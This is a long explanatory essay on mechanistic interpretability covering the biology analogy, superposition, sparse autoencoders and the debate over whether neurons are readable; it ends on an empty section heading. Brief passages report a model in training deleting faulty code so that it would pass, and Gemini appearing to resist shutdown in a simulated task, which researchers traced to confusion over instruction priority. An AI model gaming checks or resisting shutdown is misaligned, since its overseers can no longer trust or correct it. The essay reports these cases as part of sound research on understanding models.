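# Studying Neural Networks Like Organisms, and the Claim That They Cannot Be Understood

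## Studying a trained network like an organism, and what "impossible in principle" could mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large collection of numbers that no person chose. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers by trial and correction on examples. Such networks run chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and recognise objects in photographs. Engineers know how to produce these networks but mostly do not know how a finished one arrives at a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out by looking inside the network. Researchers identify its internal parts, work out how they affect one another, and disturb them to see what changes. Many of these researchers compare the work to biology.

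Other researchers doubt how far this approach can go. Some hold that a complete understanding of a large network is impossible in principle, even with better tools and bigger budgets. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "impossible".

### What a network is made of

The basic unit is the neuron, which is a small calculation and has little in common with a brain cell beyond the name. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results together with one further constant, and passes the sum through a simple rule. A common rule leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the output is

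a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The output a is the neuron's activation on that input. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, with weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of zero. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and the activation is 0. If the first input rises to 10, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2 and the activation is 2. One neuron excites the next if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

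Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A single neuron is easy to understand, but the number of neurons makes the network difficult to understand. According to MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter language model, printed in 14-point type, would cover 46 square miles of paper, about the area of San Francisco.

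Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* describes how every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. There are two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions, so they can carry something about "Texas" from early in a sentence to a later word. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position and contain the neurons described above. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

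### Grown, not designed

A language model starts with random parameters, which produce gibberish. During training, it receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. People write the algorithm, choose the layout of the layers and collect the text, but nobody writes the parts of the model that rhyme or add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

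This is why people compare training a neural network to gardening. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, told MIT Technology Review that language models are grown or evolved rather than built. The magazine compared training to making a tree grow in a certain shape, where you can steer the tree but don't decide the path of each branch. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University told Quanta Magazine that you can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still have no idea how the tomato plant works.

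Developers still intervene in how a model is "grown." When OpenAI researchers found that a model in training sometimes "fixed" faulty software by deleting the faulty code, they showed the cases to the people running the training, who changed the set-up to make cheating harder. They did not edit the part of the model responsible for the cheating, because nobody knew which part that was.

### The comparison with biology

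The fullest statement of the comparison is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model it had released in October 2024. The paper starts by comparing training to evolution, which has produced very intricate mechanisms from straightforward basic principles. The training algorithms that people design are also simple, and the mechanisms they produce appear to be quite complex. Knowing the process therefore does not tell you how the product works, just as someone who understands natural selection still has to dissect a kidney to learn what it does.

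The programme follows the same order of work as biology. Researchers first look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable. Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells and their own tools to a microscope. Researchers then map how the features interact. Anthropic's team does this with attribution graphs, diagrams of which features drove which others on one prompt. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is a wiring diagram of the brain. Finally, researchers test the map with interventions. They change the internal activity by switching a part off, boosting it or copying in activity from another input, and check whether the output changes as the map predicts. Lindsey and colleagues caution that cells are well defined, while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and shifts as the tools improve.

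Much of this goes back five years to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written by a group then at OpenAI. It proposed spending thousands of hours on the individual neurons and weights of one network, InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories. Barez and colleagues trace earlier work on the insides of networks back to the 1980s, and by 2014 researchers had shown that the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. *Zoom In* added a research programme explicitly modelled on biology. It recalled that the microscope had languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings made with one, including the first picture of a cell. It also made three claims, following the form of the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839 in a founding document of cell theory. *Zoom In* claimed that features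 are the fundamental units of neural networks, that features joined by weights form circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. It called all three claims speculative, and noted that Schwann's third claim, that cells form much as crystals do, had turned out to be horribly wrong.

Their best worked-out example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that these neurons are curve detectors. A computer-generated image optimised to excite such a neuron shows curves, as do the photographs that excite it most. Artificial drawings of curves excite it at the expected angle, while straight lines do not excite it strongly. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started.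 The neuron's incoming weights also fit with curve detection, since earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation excite it and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Later neurons that respond to circles and spirals use its output. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, based on their account of how it works, and it behaved much like the original. This is a demanding test, and few biologists could build the equivalent for an organ. However, the researchers did not rule out rare cases in which something other than a curve excites these neurons, and they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

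The biological comparison also supplied a standard of proof. Interpretability research in 2020 had no agreed way to tell good work from bad. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether users found an explanation helpful. Olah and colleagues suggested a third approach, treating a network as an object of empirical investigation, "perhaps similar to an organism in biology", and making claims about it that an experiment could refute. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. A claim about a circuit is far smaller than a claim about the whole network, but they thought that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. Much of the later dispute is about that claim. Olah and colleagues had already met one obstacle to it in neurons that respond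 to several unrelated things, such as one that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

*Zoom In* borrowed the idea of motifs from systems biology. Motifs are small wiring patterns that recur across many biological networks, and biologists look for them because once they understand a motif, they can recognise it elsewhere. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found one feature pushing towards an answer both directly and through an intermediate feature, a pattern that biologists already knew as a coherent feedforward loop.

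By 2025 the comparison had reached the general press. Quanta Magazine described interpretability as a field inspired by neuroscience and likened editing parameters to ultra-targeted brain surgery. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review ran a feature by Will Douglas Heaven titled "The new biologists", which portrayed language models as city-size alien creatures. Batson told him that the work is a biological type of analysis and "not like math or physics". Other outlets picked up the story, including the technology site TechSpot, under the headline *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. The headline is a fair summary of the approach but leaves open whether the method succeeds.

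### Where the comparison breaks down

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job often seemed much easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, while someone studying an artificial network can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, without noise or synaptic fatigue. Neuroscientists have also worked hard to map the brain's connections, but even a finished map would lack the strength of each connection. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* also notes that in an artificial network, all the connections and their weights are available to read. In image networks, many neurons are copies of one neuron applied at different places in the picture, which can cut the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more.

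A network is also a file, so anyone who has it can make an exact copy, damage the copy, and compare it with the original on the same input. The same network given the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Chatbots vary their answers because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but a researcher can switch that off. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment from the same starting state, which physiologists cannot do with an animal.

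Some differences, however, make brains easier to study than artificial networks. Long or widespread computation takes extra energy in a brain, which favours keeping related activity close together, and brain regions specialise in fairly consistent ways. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises both points, since a rough idea of what a region does gives an investigator somewhere to start. It also notes that individual biological neurons are more sophisticated than artificial ones, which makes brains harder to study.

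Living things also share ancestors, which is why work on yeast or mice teaches us about people. Networks have no common descent to guarantee shared parts. Olah and colleagues asked what cell biology would be like if every species had a completely different set of organelles, and they conceded that their own evidence for shared features was anecdotal: a couple of simple feature types that kept turning up in several image networks. If networks share little, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope, in Olah and colleagues' words, that these "stop changing every year", which has not happened.

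Perhaps the most important lesson of the comparison is that detailed data about a network do not amount to an explanation of it. Researchers who have a network's file already hold the kind of data that neuroscientists wish they had about the brain. Yet, as Quanta Magazine observed, a person cannot use the numbers to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. The case for impossibility therefore has to show that something would stop even an investigator who can measure everything. It cannot rest on hidden or noisy data, as it might for the brain.

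### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People use "understanding" for at least three abilities. Explaining a behaviour means identifying the internal causes that produced it. Predicting means saying what the network will do on an input that nobody has tried. Controlling means changing the behaviour as intended without spoiling something else. These abilities often go together for a machine that people designed, but with a trained network people can have one without the others.

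Predicting a network's behaviour without explaining it is easy in one sense, because a copy of the network predicts the original perfectly. Kimmel (2026) raises a similar issue for biology in *The new era of predictive biology*, asking whether AI-powered prediction will replace the need to understand the individual components of living systems. Control without explanation is also common, since training shapes a network's behaviour without explaining it. It is more surprising when someone finds a mechanism and still cannot control the behaviour. Researchers sometimes have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, then find that they can alter the model's "knowledge" of it by editing a different place. Barez and colleagues include this problem among the limits of current work, noting that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee reliable control.

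An explanation can also improve prediction only in a general way. In July 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment on how Claude handles the colour of bananas. One part of the model accounts for the answer that bananas are yellow, and a different part accounts for the answer that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Someone who knows this should expect the model to contradict itself occasionally, but still could not predict which question it will do this on next.

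### Four questions to put to any claim of impossibility

MIT Technology Review says that nobody quite understands these machines, and a few lines later it quotes Dan Mossing, a research scientist at OpenAI: "You can never really fully grasp it in a human brain." Mossing's claim is stronger because it covers all time, not only the present, but a reader can easily mistake one claim for the other. It helps to ask what exactly the stronger claim says cannot be understood, by whom, and in which networks, and how firmly the argument establishes it.

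Understanding a network can mean explaining a single behaviour, such as why it gave one answer to one prompt, or explaining everything it does. Here, a complete understanding means an account from which someone could quickly answer any question about the network's behaviour and its internal causes. Speed matters because many of the questions people care about cover all prompts, such as whether any input would make a model give out a password. Running the network shows what it does on one prompt, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of twenty tokens, far too many to try. An argument against complete understanding may not apply to partial understanding, which answers only some questions.

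Mossing's remark is about a human brain, presumably a single one. By that measure nobody understands the human body either, but medicine still works, using many specialists and a large literature. A team with computers can keep track of more than one person can, and a team whose AI systems do part of the analysis can keep track of even more. Barez and colleagues treat such automation as a separate research direction. They also allow that networks may use concepts for which people have no natural description. If an AI system found a correct account in such terms and no human could follow it, people would disagree about whether anyone had understood the network. Anyone who argues that understanding a network is impossible should say whether they mean for one person, for a team with computers, or for a team aided by AI systems.

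A claim that networks cannot be understood also depends on which networks it covers. A proof about all possible networks has to include the hardest cases, such as networks that somebody deliberately scrambled. Training may produce networks like these often or never, and the proof alone does not establish which. Developers can also try to make networks that are easier to read. Mossing's team at OpenAI is working on one, though he expects it to be far less efficient than an ordinary model and says it may not work. If it did, a claim about the networks that companies train today would not apply to it.

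Some arguments that networks cannot be understood are theorems, which are certain given their definitions, though we still have to check whether those definitions match what anyone wanted to know. Others are bets that extrapolate from experience. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom held these networks to be inscrutable black boxes, and the curve detectors alone show that this was too strong. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. "Impossible in principle" should mean that logic rules out understanding a network, or that understanding it would unavoidably require more resources than any future tool could supply, rather than that most attempts so far have failed.

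### The two camps

Some researchers expect understanding of neural networks to keep growing and see no fundamental limit to it. Amodei describes Olah's research as a systematic attempt to open the black box and understand all its pieces, and Barez and colleagues list "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, among six current orientations in the field. Their survey acknowledges that explanations are often incomplete, that the methods scale poorly, and that a finding in one model may not transfer to another. Yet they call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" and cite active research on each. This is their judgement about where the research is heading, and they do not prove that the challenges will be overcome.

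Sceptics think that some barriers to understanding neural networks are fundamental, but they disagree about which. Some argue that a full account would need too many experiments. Others argue that there is no shortcut to running the network, that a huge model can't be compressed into a short description, that several explanations can fit the same data, or that components may be the wrong level to study. Most accept that partial understanding is possible but think complete understanding is not, and some interpretability researchers agree. Mossing, who works on interpretability tools, says nobody will ever fully understand the models. Neel Nanda, who does similar research at Google DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that excitement about fully explaining them has ebbed and that the attempt has not gone especially well. He is still optimistic because he thinks researchers can do plenty of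 useful work without understanding every detail. For example, Google's model Gemini had appeared to prevent people from turning it off in a simulated task, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda and his colleagues used several interpretability tools to investigate and concluded that the model was confused about which of its instructions mattered more. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, it allowed the shutdown.

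## The units of study: neurons, features and how concepts are packed together

The neuron is the obvious part to study first, because a network comes already divided into neurons. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, researchers could label them one at a time and then trace the connections. Some neurons do seem to work this way. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* describes a "Canada" neuron that OpenAI found in a very small language model, which seemed to hold everything the model knew about Canada. But the cat and car neuron in *Zoom In* is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Its firing alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting large language models.

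The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can look polysemantic for several reasons. The computation may need a mixture of things that people keep apart, or the neuron may track a single concept that the observer doesn't know. The discussion of the post gives entropy as an example. Someone who had never heard of entropy would see a quantity that rises when two gases mix and in situations that seem unrelated to gases, and might conclude that it had several meanings.

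### Three concepts in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Researchers at Anthropic and Harvard studied how this could work in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their toy network receives a list x of feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

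h = Wx,  y = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and each column is the direction in which the network stores that feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average squared difference between y and x.

Suppose there are three concepts, Texas, jazz and measles, and only two neurons in the middle. On a sheet of paper, the first neuron's activation could be the horizontal position and the second neuron's the vertical position. (These neurons can have negative activations.) Three directions fit on the sheet with the least overlap if they point 120 degrees apart:

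Texas = (1, 0),  jazz = (−0.5, 0.87),  measles = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a concept back, the network multiplies the stored pair by that concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. A text about Texas alone produces the pair (1, 0). The reading for Texas is 1, and the readings for jazz and measles are both −0.5. These two unwanted readings are interference. With the constants at zero, the rule max(0, …) changes both to 0, and the network rebuilds the list (1, 0, 0).

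The network does worse when two concepts occur together. A text about jazz in Texas produces the sum of the two directions, (0.5, 0.87). The readouts are 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for jazz and −1 for measles, so the network recovers both concepts at half their true strength. If all three concepts occur together, their directions sum to (0, 0) and the network recovers nothing.

Whether overlapping the concepts is better than giving Texas and jazz a neuron each and ignoring measles depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, always at strength 1, the overlapping arrangement has an average total squared error of about 0.00015. Ignoring measles gives an error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. But if each concept appears in half of all texts, the error is 0.56 with overlap and only 0.50 when measles is ignored. Superposition therefore gives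 a lower error when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Most concepts are sparse in ordinary text, since few sentences mention measles, for example.

The example also shows how superposition would produce polysemantic neurons. The first neuron has an activation of −0.5 for both jazz and measles, so nobody could tell them apart by watching that neuron alone. Only the pattern across both neurons separates them. If real networks work like this, features are directions across many neurons, and studying neurons one by one is a mistake.

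*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the matrix WᵀW to show all the interference at once. In the example, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The paper also gives a rough measure of features per neuron, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, which is 3/2 here. In a larger network with 5,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.014, so the network could hold far more than 5,000 features with little interference between any two.

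Even with superposition, a network may not represent every feature. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which treats all features as equally important, the network has a partial phase in which it overlaps some features and drops others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy networks represent frequent features better than rare ones, and that they store most features either at nearly full strength or hardly at all.

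All this shows that superposition can happen, but not that it happens in ChatGPT. The best evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* was that real networks contain polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as clean ones, as the toy models predicted. This evidence was indirect, and polysemantic neurons could have other causes. The researchers thought superposition itself was likely to carry over to real networks, but were much less certain about the geometry, such as the triangle above.

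### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations using a few features at a time.

The researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place. This is often the residual stream, the list that every layer reads and adds to. Each recorded list x is one input to the autoencoder. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f:

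f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ).

Each number in f is the strength of one candidate feature. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up to get a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

An autoencoder with so much room could simply copy its input without separating anything, so training also includes a sparsity penalty. In a common version, training minimises

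‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ).

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Other versions omit the penalty, keep the few strongest features and set the rest to zero.

The penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns. In the example, the activations for jazz in Texas were (0.5, 0.87). The decoder can rebuild this pair from the Texas and jazz directions, each at strength 1, with a penalty of 2λ. But if the autoencoder has a spare slot, a single feature that points straight at (0.5, 0.87) can rebuild the pair with a penalty of λ. Training would then favour a separate "Texas jazz" feature, even though the toy network was built from Texas and jazz. A list of features therefore depends on the design of the autoencoder as well as on the model under study.

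Training produces unnamed directions, and another language model usually writes their labels. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such features, has one from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled this feature, one of about 65,000 in its autoencoder, "James Haley or names like James+last name". The label doesn't make clear whether the feature stands for one man or for any James with a surname. The label is best treated as a hypothesis, which someone could test by giving Qwen3-32B texts about other Jameses.

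The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is whatever the features fail to capture. To find out whether it matters, researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and measure its loss, which scores how far off its next-token predictions are. The results in 2024 were poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Studying circuits of such features requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may make things worse. Bushnaq thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first is much worse, because the last improvements take the most computing power to train. Neel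 Nanda replied that this seemed true, although the conversion into computing power is hard to do well, and he guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

Other criticisms concern the features themselves. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that autoencoders reconstruct activations well but consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity, perhaps because the network also encodes how features combine. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of annotated rap lyrics about the field, says that training autoencoders is more art than science and that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from autoencoders, while Anthropic's attribution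 graphs rely on a related method, the cross-layer transcoder.

### The "dark matter" worry

By mid-2024 researchers had extracted tens of millions of features from models such as Claude and GPT-4. Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, worried about the features they had not found. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he suggested that exceptionally rare features may exist and may even be the vast majority, although each matters less because it seldom comes up. He thought that resolving features rarer than some level might be "effectively impossible". He compared these features to dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers believe makes up most of the matter in the universe.

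Rare features would be hard for a sparse autoencoder to learn, because it learns a feature only from texts in which that feature is active. If a feature appears once in a billion tokens, collecting a thousand examples means running the model on a trillion tokens. The feature also needs its own slot in the autoencoder, and training is unlikely to give it one because leaving it out hardly raises the average error. Labelling a rare feature also requires finding examples of it. Neuronpedia's page for the James feature draws its examples from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about two million tokens. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of appearing there.

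Rare features can still matter. Leaving out a feature that responds only to a secret trigger phrase would add almost nothing to the average error, but that feature might be the one an auditor most wants to find.

Still, this is a practical limit, not a proof that anything is unknowable. Olah qualified his claim with "may" and "barring significant breakthroughs". He was worried about the resources needed by one family of methods, which can learn a feature only if it appears in the text they use. Whatever produces a rare response is in the network's weights, and investigators have all of those. If they suspect that a model has a feature for some obscure disease, they can write a hundred texts about the disease and look for it. This doesn't help with features nobody has thought of, but it shows that rarity alone doesn't make a feature impossible to find. Some of the dark matter may also not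 exist, since the toy networks hardly stored their rarest features at all.

### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the people who first described polysemantic neurons, said he had been wrong about them. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can understand most neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

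Part of Cammarata's case concerns a circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

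Cammarata also retrained the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and on flaws in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow". When he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a good test of superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will use the same ones for unrelated things. Instead, he found that smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, and that larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. The result is strong evidence about this image network, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more things.

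Neurons in modern language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two sides, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The figures from 2023 were much lower. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

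These numbers can't be compared directly, because the models, the tools and the definitions of success all differ. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends heavily on what counts as one job, and it changes with how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone has to decide whether these are separate jobs, and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Tools can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to fire in unrelated places until researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat", a pattern the tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text.

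He argues that many of the leftover cases come from a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings in small steps. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The finished neuron might look polysemantic to someone who hadn't watched it during training and seen how its meanings are connected. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because with enough ingenuity people can find a link between almost any two things. A proposed link should therefore predict something new about when the neuron fires.

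### Testing the neurons of one model

A companion study in November tested the idea more formally. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team described three ways neurons could have turned out to be the wrong unit of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to things that no short description covers, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

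They began by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts for each token and setting the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. This is not the same as deleting 92.2% of the neurons, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The result shows that, on average, the model's prediction for any one token depends mostly on a small share of the expert neurons. The experiment did not test whether people can understand those neurons.

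Next the team examined what neurons are for. A neuron can do the same job in two texts that look unrelated, so they traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output. For each neuron, they grouped the cases that worked alike into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron deals mainly with Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that even these have only a few modes that matter.

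Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even a description like "the American West" would do well, because most random text has nothing to do with either. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be harder. Accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms when a neuron seldom fires. If it fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the others, there will be about fifty false alarms for every correct detection.

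The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the neuron's description. The guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The test is causal because the description had to be good enough to stand in for the neuron while the model ran, but it covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which suggests a way to look for rare responses without waiting for them to appear in existing text.

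### What other researchers replied

MIT Technology Review found one researcher who called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year. Other reactions were much cooler, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure could be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher can label most neurons and still know very little about how a model works.

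Goodfire sells interpretability, so it also gains financially if people believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire has at least been willing to argue against its old methods, since its earlier *understanding and steering llama 3* described sparse autoencoders as the most successful class of interpreter models so far. Its financial interest is still a reason to want outside tests, and some have already appeared.

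The most detailed one, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), supports part of the claim and weakens another part. It points out that Goodfire's 92.2% came from a single model and left out that model's "shared expert", an MLP that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. The study then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons still rose, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, so larger models leave more to interpret. The study measured only how many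 neurons a model needs, and a test of Cammarata's 90% figure is still to come.

The results may not hold for unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test the neuron descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection also applies to the 2.9% figure, because an average over ordinary text can stay low even if switching off the weak activations ruins the model's behaviour on a few unusual prompts.

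The best independent support comes from a two-part study by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, so it has one effect on the output even though its inputs make it look polysemantic. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This result is easier to trust than a count of "jobs" because it depends less on judging which inputs are related, although someone still has to judge whether two outputs are related.

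None of this rules out superposition elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and the toy models could still describe how information travels between them. Researchers who study the residual stream would still need a way to separate overlapping features, whether with sparse autoencoders or something better.

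### Readable parts and the whole network

If most neurons turn out to be readable, that would greatly weaken the argument that networks cannot be understood because they have no parts a person could recognise. Researchers could also study the network itself, which would avoid the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. They would also know how many units there are to study, which they do not know for features.

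Readable neurons already have some practical uses. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects neurons by what they respond to and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had altered with extra training.

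Complete understanding would require knowing how the neurons act together. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A set of 286,000 active neurons contains about 41 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs may not matter, but labels on the individual neurons do not show which ones do. For example, a model might have one neuron that clearly represents questions about poisons and another that clearly represents speakers who say they are doctors. Whether the model answers a doctor's question about poisons depends on how later neurons combine both signals with anything else in the prompt that weighs for or against answering.

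## Tracing a computation with attribution graphs and testing it by intervention

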